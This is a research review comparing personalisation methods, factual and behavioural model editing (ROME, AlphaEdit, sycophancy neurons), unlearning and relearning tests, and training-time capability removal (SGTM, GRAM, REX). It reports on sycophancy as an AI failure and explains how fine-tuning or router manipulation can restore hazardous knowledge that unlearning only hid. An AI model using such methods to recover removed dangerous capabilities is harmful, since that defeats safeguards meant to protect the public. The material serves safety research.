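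A more likely reason is that Salemi and Zamani skipped shared task training, so that no user's data could influence another user's model. PerFit's later experiments showed how much worse a private adapter can perform without that stage. For citations, Salemi and Zamani also trained the adapters to write abstracts from titles, but tested them on predicting which of two papers the user would cite. The 1.07% figure is therefore good evidence against training on one person's records alone, but weaker evidence against methods such as OPPU.

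Salemi and Zamani also looked at the users whose scores changed, and checked whether the direction of the change was related to how many records the user had. As the number of records grew, private adapters helped more often and retrieval helped less often. They concluded that retrieval suits people with little data.

This result and the one-record test may both be right, because "little data" meant different things in each. The average history in their study ranged from 16 to 205 records, so many users with short histories still had several records. They also compared different people, whose tasks may have been easier or harder for other reasons. Shortening the same person's history better isolates the effect of the amount of data, though Sui and colleagues did this on only two tasks.

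### Newer models and longer prompts

With Llama-3.1-8B, neither approach was consistently better. Cao and colleagues report these results:

| Task | No personalisation | Retrieval (four records) | Private adapter | Adapter and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 64.2% | 65.9% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| News categories | 78.9% | 80.3% | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| Film tags | 59.5% | 59.8% | 67.9% | 54.2% |
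| Ratings (error) | 0.286 | 0.393 | 0.218 | 0.223 |
| Headlines | 20.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 20.7 |
| Paper titles | 51.2 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 51.0 |

These results partly match the LINEUP study. Private adapters did better on film tags and ratings, possibly because a person's tagging and rating habits are spread across their whole history and a few retrieved records show only part of them. Retrieval did better on news, where one similar article with its category may be enough. But the private adapter's advantage on headlines and paper titles disappeared with the newer model.

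*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that the approaches complement each other because prompts supply the immediate context, while training captures lasting preferences. This is plausible, and combining retrieval with the private adapter did best on three of the six tasks. But on film tags, adding retrieval lowered the adapter's accuracy by almost 14 points, so developers need to test the combination on each task.

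A model with a long context window could instead read the user's entire history. *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) tested how well models personalise answers to deliberately vague requests when the prompt contains background about the user. Accuracy fell in every model as the context grew from about 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and smaller models declined earlier, so selecting relevant records still helped even when all of them fitted in the prompt. The study didn't test private adapters, and models newer than those it tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash, may cope better.

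### Limits of the benchmark evidence

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models and from people who left unusually long records. The LINEUP study tested about 100 users on most tasks and 49 on news. Its three training runs measure how much the results vary with the random seed, but not whether they would hold for another 100 people.

The studies also handled one task at a time. LINEUP trained a separate factor bank for each task, so its estimate of 151 MB covers only one task. A user who wants help with both headlines and film tags would need a separate code for each.

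The writing scores are even harder to interpret. Suppose a journalist wrote "Council delays vote on new bridge" and the model wrote "Bridge decision postponed by city councillors". The headlines mean nearly the same thing but share only one of their six words, so ROUGE-1 is about 17. Scores near 20 are typical on this task. A gain of half a point may reflect a few common words rather than a recognisable style.

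Changing the measure can even reverse the ranking. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on Gemma models small enough for a phone: putting past examples in the prompt, training a private adapter, and using a hypernetwork to generate an adapter from the examples. Putting examples in the prompt gave the lowest log loss, meaning the model was best at predicting what the user wrote, but the worst ROUGE-1 scores. Generated adapters usually gave the best ROUGE-1 scores.

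Augenstein and colleagues expect generated adapters to work poorly for people unlike anyone in the training data, who may still need an adapter trained for them. An average score can hide poor results for these users. People didn't judge the writing in any of these comparisons, so we don't know which method users would prefer or whether they would notice the difference.

### Updating, inspecting and deleting a user's data

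Even where the scores are close, the approaches differ in how easily a user can change or remove what the system has learned.

| Action | Retrieval | Private adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a record | Store it and use it at the next request | Train the adapter further | Update the history summary and refit the code |
| Inspect | Read the records in the prompt | Test the adapter's behaviour | Read the history, but test the effect of the code |
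| Delete one record | Remove it from the store | Retrain without it | Remove it, then recompute the summary and code |
| Delete a user | Remove all their records | Remove the adapter and any stored records | Remove the code, summary and records |

Retrieval is the easiest method to update and inspect. A user can read the prompt to see which records the model received, though not how much each one affected the answer. A user can't find out what an adapter has learned about them by reading its millions of parameters.

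Small trained modules can at least be quick to update. Cao and colleagues held back half of each user's history, then added it in five parts as if it were new feedback. Training only the personal prefix steadily improved results on paper titles but helped less with film tags, where each part contained few records. Updating the shared network as well brought scores within about a point of retraining from scratch. But updating the shared network on one person's feedback could also change other people's answers.

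Deletion is only complete if the person's data didn't train any shared part. OPPU's task adapter and LINEUP's factors learn from other users. If one of those users leaves, deleting their personal file doesn't remove their influence from the shared weights. Salemi and Zamani's private adapters avoid this because each learns from a single person, although the results suggest that this greatly reduces accuracy.

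Retrieval normally shows the user's records to whoever runs the model. To avoid this, *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) proposes keeping the records on the user's device. A large model on a server drafts an answer from the request alone, a few tokens at a time. A small model on the device reads the relevant records and replaces tokens that don't suit the user. On a benchmark of personalised questions, this method kept 90.3% to 95.7% of the quality the large model reached with direct access to the records. The server still sees the corrected text, which can reveal something about the user.

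## Can editing a few weights change one behaviour of a finished model?

A service can delete a user's adapter because it keeps the adapter in a separate file. The facts and behaviours a model learned in pretraining aren't stored separately, so to change one, a developer has to work out which weights to alter and then alter them without disturbing everything else those weights do.

### Finding and rewriting a fact

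Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. Run it normally on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every hidden state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
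3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state to its value from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring an MLP's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention's output. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject.

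Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second matrix W of one such MLP as a store of keys and values. The key is the vector that enters W when the model reads the end of the subject's name, and the value is the vector that comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the key k* over short random texts that end with "Space Needle". It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it solves a constrained least-squares problem:

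minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

K and V hold the existing keys and values, so the new matrix Ŵ must return the new value for the Space Needle and should otherwise behave as much like W as possible. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C = KKᵀ measures how heavily the existing keys use each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. The update has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter, but a formula gives it directly once k* and v* are known.

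Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. The first number in a value favours "Seattle" and the second favours "Paris". The Space Needle's key is (1, 1). W maps this key to (1, 0), and the edit should change that output to (0, 1). Other facts use the first key direction four times as heavily as the second, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The table compares ROME's update with a plain update that ignores C.

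| Key | Original output | Plain update | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Common direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Rare direction (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.8, 0.8) |

Both updates install the new fact, but ROME disturbs the common direction less because it puts most of the change in the direction that other facts rarely use.

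ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT (2023) solves for thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a stricter form of protection. It takes a sample of facts to preserve, with keys K₀, and finds the directions that those keys don't use. A matrix P then projects every update Δ onto the unused directions, so that PK₀ = 0 and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

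The outputs for the sampled keys therefore don't change. In the small example, if the protected facts used only the first direction, the key (1, 0) would still return exactly (1, 0). The whole change would have to be made through the rare key (0, 1), which would then return (−1, 1). The guarantee covers only the sampled keys in the edited matrix, so other facts may still change.

### How well edited facts hold up

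An edit usually counts as a success if the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases of it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) also tests edits with negated and fact-checking questions. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, a model that has only linked the two names might also complete "The Space Needle is not in the city of" with "Paris". The paper found that even leading methods often rely on such shortcuts instead of encoding what the new fact means. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so the edited model may still not mention the Space Needle when asked to name landmarks in Paris.

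Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the AlphaEdit experiments and then made many more edits. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
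| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The test compares two answers, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. After 5,000 edits, all four models scored at that level. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the edits had used up the free directions, but they can't explain why GPT-J recovered and don't rule out a fault in the evaluation.

After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on questions about subjects similar to the edited ones had fallen from 89.5% to 69.0%. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, though a bug in the published code may have caused some of this. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's MMLU score had dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and it had become worse at telling which requests to refuse. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers are built differently.

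*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) made up to 1,000 edits one after another and tested the models under conditions meant to resemble real use. Most methods did badly long before the 1,000th edit. The edited models gave the intended answer only 9.3% of the time on average, except with FT-M, a fine-tuning method, which reached 40.5%. The specialised methods can still be useful for correcting a few isolated facts, but these results give little support for using them to keep a model up to date.

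### Training the parts tied to sycophancy

To change a behaviour such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, researchers search for the components that most affect it, because the behaviour has no single subject whose key they could look up. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) introduced pinpoint tuning, which trains only the attention heads most responsible for sycophancy. The paper reports that this reduced sycophancy more than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did, with no loss of general ability.

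*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) compares pinpoint tuning with methods that don't select particular heads. The paper's proposed method is reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the model's own answers, so it doesn't need correct answers to train on. On a true/false test, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4% of the time after this training, down from 23%. Pinpoint tuning and fine-tuning on synthetic examples, which both use correct answers, gave comparable results. Selecting heads may therefore not be necessary for a reduction of this size.

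In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) instead selected neurons, the intermediate numbers that an MLP computes between its matrices. They passed the model's internal activity through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a long vector as a small number of active features. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise sycophantic answers from those features, traced its largest weights back to about 3% of the neurons, and trained only the model weights attached to those neurons. The table shows how often two Gemma-2 models chose the sycophantic answer out of two on three sets of questions.

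| Model | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, before | 91.3% | 50.2% | 90.4% |
| 2 billion weights, after | 50.0% | 79.6% | 50.2% |
| 9 billion weights, before | 98.6% | 74.2% | 98.7% |
| 9 billion weights, after | 83.4% | 86.1% | 60.8% |

Sycophancy fell on two of the three question sets but rose on the political one, although the paper's text describes all three results as improvements. Even the scores near 50% are ambiguous, because a model would score about 50% whether it ignored the user's opinion or picked answers at random. A test of general abilities might have distinguished these two explanations, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't run one. They also didn't train randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

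They also trained a second set of neurons, chosen with a classifier that read the model's hidden states directly. The two classifiers put their largest weights in very different places, yet training either set produced the same pattern of results, including the rise on political questions. This suggests that the exact choice of neurons mattered less than the training examples.

### Switching neurons off

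Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, changed behaviour without any training. They gave a model pairs of prompts with a correct and an incorrect premise and scored each neuron as

score = (how strongly the neuron favours "No" over "Yes") × (how much its activity changes between the two prompts)

Qwen3.5-2B abandoned a correct answer in 11 of 30 conversations when the user expressed doubt. After its 20 highest-scoring neurons were set to zero, it no longer did so in any conversation.

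The same neurons also help the model correct false claims in users' questions. The unedited model corrected 51.5% of 200 such claims. It corrected none when just 10 of the neurons were set to zero, and 88% when the activity of those 10 was doubled. Liu and colleagues think the neurons make the model second-guess whatever was said before, which helps when the user has made a mistake but hurts when the model was right. A developer who tested the edit only on the 30 conversations would have judged it a complete success.

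The effect was also less complete in a larger model, Qwen3-4B, where setting 50 neurons to zero reduced the share of abandoned answers from 60% to 16.7%. Liu and colleagues don't compare these sycophancy results with the results of setting random neurons to zero.

Edits to a model's personality have had broader side effects. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined an older method that strengthens or weakens traits such as extraversion and agreeableness in Llama-3-8B by changing the activity of about 20,000 neurons while the model runs. The unedited model solved 75.4% of grade-school mathematics problems. On average, strengthening a trait lowered that score by 16 percentage points, and weakening one lowered it by 41. The paper's own method, which changes about 700 neurons per trait, lowered the score by 10 points when strengthening a trait and 5 when weakening one.

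But the smaller edit was also weaker. At the strength used for the mathematics test, the intended trait scored about 8.0 out of 10, compared with 9.4 for the older method. Prompting the model to be, say, an extraverted person scored 8.7. Part of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from changing the personality less. A developer also has little reason to edit neurons if a sentence in the prompt is enough.

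### Does a part that affects a behaviour also store it?

A successful edit does not show that the fact or behaviour was stored in the edited weights. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, with 10 neurons switched off, the model's answer agreed that London was the capital of France and then gave the capital as Paris. The neurons affected whether the answer began with "yes" or "no", but switching them off did not remove the fact from the model.

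A part can also direct information stored elsewhere. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that the attention heads most important for following instructions attended unusually strongly to the instructions in the prompt, which suggests that they route information to other parts. Liu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-weight Qwen model before and after it was trained to be an assistant. All the weight changes above their threshold were in attention, and none were in the 50 neurons they had identified as controlling one of the trained behaviours. Smaller changes to those neurons may have fallen below the threshold, but the neurons that control a behaviour needn't be the ones that training changed most.

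The evidence is mixed on whether editing "hallucination neurons" can control how often a model says false things. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified a small set of neurons whose activity predicts when a model will state something false. Amplifying them made models more likely to accept false premises and misleading context, and suppressing them had the opposite effect. But *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) set such neurons to zero in three models and found that the rate of false answers changed by only 0.19 percentage points, which could easily be chance. It concludes that the neurons predict hallucination well but don't control it by themselves.

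Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did find an effect. Setting nine of these neurons to zero in a Gemma model lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons from the same layers were set to zero. The difference is only one point, and if the neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy.

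Cavus and colleagues also checked whether other neurons could have replaced the selected ones. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. If two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, a classifier limited to a few neurons needs only one of them, and which one it uses may depend on small details of the data. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the selected sets overlapped only partly. A random-neuron control can't detect this problem, because randomly chosen neurons are unlikely to include the close substitutes.

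Some behaviours may not be confined to a small part of the model. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) tried to reproduce the effect of an intervention against sycophancy using only some of a model's internal connections. For one version of the intervention, it took 16,451 connections to pass the paper's 85% threshold. A more efficient search might find a smaller set, but this result gives little support to the idea that a few connections control sycophancy.

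*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that editing elsewhere in the network could work better than editing where tracing finds the strongest effect. It also points out that a successful edit doesn't prove that the edited part was necessary. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. Each layer adds its output to the same running vector, so a change in one layer can override what another contributes.

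This flexibility is convenient for a developer who only wants a new answer. But it is a problem when the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge, because overriding the old answer may leave that knowledge in place.

### Unlearning by scrambling hidden states

Unlearning methods aim to stop a finished model from showing certain knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026) divides them into methods that change weights and methods that intervene while the model runs, for example by filtering its reasoning. Gradient ascent, a simple weight-based method, trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable. This can ruin a model's writing, as it did in the toxicity experiment with GPT-2, so developers usually combine it with ordinary training on text whose content the model should keep.

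RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), introduced in 2024, works on the hidden states in the middle of the model. It picks a random direction u once and then trains a few layers to minimise

‖h(x_forget) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_keep) − h₀(x_keep)‖²

Here h is the hidden state of the model being trained, and h₀ is that of the original model. The first term pushes the hidden states for unwanted material towards the same meaningless vector, and c sets that vector's length. The second term keeps the hidden states for other text as they were in the original model, and α sets the weight of this term. When a question involves the unwanted subject, later layers receive something close to noise and can't produce a good answer.

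The trained layers can satisfy this formula by recognising the subject and scrambling the signal, without removing the knowledge from the weights. As with subtracting a task vector for toxicity, a change in the model's output doesn't show that an ability is gone. *K-Bench* criticises weight-based methods for assuming that question-and-answer tests are enough to reveal any remaining knowledge.

### Does the removed knowledge come back?

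A relearning test fine-tunes the model briefly after unlearning and checks whether the knowledge returns. If the test trains on the same facts that it later asks about, however, it may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by using collections of facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They tested Llama 3 8B in three stages:

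1. Apply an unlearning method to all the facts in a collection.
2. Fine-tune the model on 628 of those facts.
3. Test it on 157 other facts from the collection, which the fine-tuning didn't include.

A model that had lost the 157 facts should do little better than guess. Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same fine-tuning and divided the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's to get a recovery rate. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on text to keep, and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The methods had mostly hidden the facts, and training the model to reveal some of them also brought back the others.

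These figures come from models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material, so the unlearning might have been too weak. But fine-tuning still recovered much of the hidden knowledge when Deeb and Roger made RMU strong enough to ruin the model's general performance.

The results differed for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and birth years, then applied the same unlearning methods. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two. Since guessing earns some correct answers on multiple-choice questions, a rate this low may mean that little knowledge was left. Facts added by fine-tuning may be stored more superficially and so easier to erase. Researchers who test a method by teaching a model invented facts and then removing them may therefore overestimate how well it would work on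 knowledge from pretraining.

A low recovery rate also wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not recover the rest. The test is hard to apply to skills such as programming, because training on one part of a skill improves the others, so researchers can't tell whether the training recovered the old skill or taught it again.

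## Can a capability be trained into parts that can be removed?

Unlearning often fails because it starts after a subject has spread through the model's weights. A developer who controls training can decide beforehand which weights may learn the subject, then delete them. The main alternative is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted text out of pretraining. Filtering works well if the labels are accurate, but a developer who wants two versions of the model, one with the subject and one without, has to pretrain twice.

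### Sending each update to chosen weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed training one model on all the text while controlling which weights each example can change. In its simplest form, the change to weight i is

Δθᵢ = −η mᵢ(x) gᵢ(x)

where η is the learning rate, gᵢ(x) is the gradient from example x, and mᵢ(x) is 1 or 0. For a text about viruses, m would be 1 only in a reserved part of the model. Unlike the mask of most sparse adapters, this one changes from one example to the next. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part.

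Training a capability into removable weights can work even if some of the unwanted text has no label. Suppose a model has one ordinary weight c and one reserved weight m, both starting at 0, and it has learned a fact when c + m = 1. Half of the examples containing the fact are labelled. A labelled example moves only m, while an unlabelled one moves c and m equally. If the two kinds alternate in small steps, m moves twice as far as c, and training ends near m = 2/3 and c = 1/3. Deleting m then removes two thirds of the fact. If the developer instead filters out the labelled examples, the unlabelled ones can still move c to 1.

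Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The reserved part also learns to predict the unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. In a model with 303 million weights, they sent the updates for the token "California" through a single number in the hidden state. That number also became linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had never sent the updates for those tokens through it.

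One experiment tested removal on a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. When only some of the tree and forest stories were labelled, routing the labelled ones to one part of the model and then deleting that part made the model worse at such stories than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data did. The difference remained after the model was retrained on 64 of the tree and forest stories. But deletion also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

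A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, had the same problem. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the log loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 repair steps on ordinary text and some retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. This suggests that the removal had some lasting effect specific to virology, although retraining on two examples is a very weak test of relearning.

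### Training the model to work without the reserved part

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that does less damage, called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons in every layer, then treated three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Reserved weights | Weights that training updates |
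|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as safe | Off | All the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

Switching the reserved weights off for safe text teaches the model to do without them, so deleting them later harms the model less. The original method also blocked part of the gradient on its way back through the model, which disturbed the training of earlier layers. SGTM computes the whole gradient, then discards the entries for weights that shouldn't change.

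Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-weight model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted ability. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. At 20%, this came to 144 million tokens, and a model trained with only the labelled Spanish filtered out would have learned from all of them. After the removable part was deleted, their model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

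SGTM also made the model slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model finished training about as good at English as the filtered model was 80% of the way through its training. Spanish is also easier to remove than most of the dangerous subjects would be, because it uses many tokens that are rare in English.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a second, more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Wikipedia's own classifier labels whole articles, so an article about a chemist or an epidemic may contain biology without the label. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

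The table shows what share of its training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on each kind of article. Lower figures are better for biology, and higher ones are better for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

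SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter did and kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The filtered models scored above 100% on culture, geography and history because they were trained on more text about those subjects with the compute saved on biology.

The removal also held up well in a relearning test. The SGTM model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning on biology to return to the ordinary model's level, the same number as the strictly filtered model. Those steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as much as the original training set contained. A model unlearned with RMU, the method that scrambles hidden states, needed 50 steps. The SGTM result is close to the best a developer could expect, since a model that needs this much data is learning the subject almost from the beginning.

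However, the SGTM model was poor at biology even before deletion, at a level an ordinary model could reach with only 15% of the compute. The reserved part was too small and isolated to learn the subject properly. This matters only if the developer wants to offer biologists a full version as well as the safe one. With looser masks and more reserved neurons, the full version reached 70%, but the version without the reserved part also rose, from 1% to 12%.

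### One model with several capability profiles

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps both versions useful. The paper defines a capability profile as the set of abilities a model should have. A vaccine laboratory might get a model with virology but not cybersecurity, a security firm might get one with cybersecurity but not virology, and the general public might get one with neither. Filtering would require a separate model for each profile.

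Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each layer a large core MLP and one small MLP for each restricted subject. The small ones are the auxiliary modules. For an incoming vector h, the output is

E_core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the operator has switched that module on and 0 if not. Unlike the choices of a mixture-of-experts router, the operator's setting applies to every token.

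During pretraining, the subject of each batch determines what runs and what changes. The probabilities below are those from the main test.

| Batch | What runs | What training updates |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module 20% of the time | Everything that runs |
| Text on a restricted subject | The core and that subject's module | The module always, the core half the time |
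| Unlabelled text (in one experiment) | The core and all modules | Everything |

In the last column, "core" includes the attention layers and all other shared weights. Running a random module on some general text makes the core work well whether or not a module is on. In an experiment on short stories, the core did best with the modules off if they had never run on general text. If a module always ran on general text, the core came to depend on it and did worse with the modules off.

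### The compute ratio

To measure removal, Roland and colleagues first train an ordinary model on all the text and record how its loss on each subject falls. They fit a curve to that record,

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. The inverse of this curve, L⁻¹, turns any loss back into a number of steps. A tested model's compute ratio is

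L⁻¹(tested model's loss) / L⁻¹(ordinary model's final loss)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps, and its loss on virology is 2.7 at step 12,000 and 2.5 at the end. If a model with virology removed has a loss of 2.7 on virology, its ratio is 12,000/20,000, or 0.6.

Much of predicting a virology paper is predicting grammar and common words, which a model can learn from any text, so this result doesn't mean the model has 60% of a virologist's knowledge. In the story experiment, models trained with a topic's stories filtered out still had an average ratio of 0.78 on that topic. A filtered model's ratio is therefore a better baseline than zero. GRAM's ratio with the topic's module off was 0.77, so it removed about as much as filtering did.

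GRAM lets restricted text update the core because more sharing makes the full version better, although it also makes removal less complete. In the story experiment, when restricted text never updated the core, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for topics whose module was on. When it always did, those ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04.

### Four restricted subjects in an 800-million-weight model

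The main test used 16 billion tokens of general web text, scientific papers and code. The restricted subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues put general scientific papers in the core data so that the modules would have to learn the subjects rather than the layout of a paper. Each module had 49 million weights, so the four together increased the model's size by about a quarter.

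They compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained without any of the four subjects and four trained with one subject each. When GRAM's modules were switched on or off to match each filtered model, its ratios on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects were all close to that model's. GRAM needed one training run instead of five.

Removal with GRAM was also harder to reverse than unlearning. The relearning test consisted of fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of a removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and keeping the best result. This fine-tuning mostly undid MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did.

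### Do ordinary LoRA adapters do the same job?

A developer could also pretrain a model without the restricted text, freeze it and train an ordinary LoRA adapter on each subject. Roland and colleagues tested this with adapters of the same size as GRAM's modules. LoRA did about as well as GRAM on kept and removed subjects when every label was correct, and its removal was about as hard to reverse. This makes sense because both methods put the knowledge in a part that the operator can leave out. But the test suited LoRA because each subject had only 40 million tokens, with little repetition. Schulman's experiments showed that a low-rank adapter can run out of capacity with more data.

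The two methods differed more when modules or adapters for several subjects were on at once. GRAM's virology score stayed the same when the other three modules were also on, while LoRA's scores fell on every subject when its adapters were added together. The experiments on merging showed that separately trained updates can interfere with each other. GRAM may have avoided this because its modules trained alongside a core that was learning from all the subjects. But GRAM never trained with all its modules on, and Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for the result. If it holds, four modules provide 2⁴ = 16 profiles from a single training run.

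The type of module doesn't seem to matter much. In a smaller test, GRAM and the method of adding modules to a filtered model each worked about equally well whether the modules were small MLPs or LoRA adapters. The difference comes from how training routes the updates.

GRAM showed its clearest advantage when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from the training data of a 400-million-weight model. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned the restricted subjects from it. GRAM trained the core and all the modules together on this text. With all the modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 instead of 0.99.

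Absorption is the likely reason, although the researchers haven't tested that directly. The missing labels were also unrelated to the text's content, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of document, such as a dangerous method described in everyday language. A module may not absorb text that looks unlike its labelled examples.

### Larger models and small relearning budgets

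Roland and colleagues repeated the test, keeping virology and removing the other subjects, on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the data in proportion to model size. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. The ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, and the relearning test recovered less.

The lower ratio probably reflects what the ordinary model learns. A small model improves on cybersecurity papers mostly by learning general language, which a filtered model also learns. A larger model learns more about cybersecurity itself, so the filtered model falls further behind.

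The relearning result needs more caution because the test used about half a million tokens at every model size. That was roughly a fifth of the original text on a subject for the smallest model but only about 0.2% for the largest, so the removal may look more durable in large models partly because the test was relatively much weaker. Someone with more text and computing power would recover more of the capability, and Roland and colleagues expect this to hold even for filtered models. They also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

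All these results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can answer a virologist's questions or help someone carry out a task.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require the developer to choose the subjects before pretraining. If another subject later turns out to be dangerous, it has no module, and adding one by the same method means pretraining again. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, avoid this with REX, which moves knowledge within a mixture-of-experts model that has already finished pretraining:

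1. **Copy.** Count how often hazardous text and general text use each expert. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two, and weaken the originals, for example by halving their output.
2. **Separate.** Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts. General text can't use the new experts and updates only the old ones. Two extra terms in the loss teach the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them.
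3. **Delete.** Remove the new experts and their entries in the router.
4. **Clean up.** Apply a light round of RMU to the experts that remain in a few early layers.

Step 1 uses the difference so that REX doesn't pick experts just because they process many tokens of all kinds. An expert that processes 10% of the hazardous tokens and 9% of the general ones scores 1 point. Another that processes 4% and 0.5% scores 3.5 points, so REX would copy it first.

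Deleting experts also avoids a weakness of unlearning in these models. *GRIP* (2026) describes how unlearning can train the router to avoid the experts that hold the knowledge while leaving those experts intact. An attacker who controls the router could then force it to use them again.

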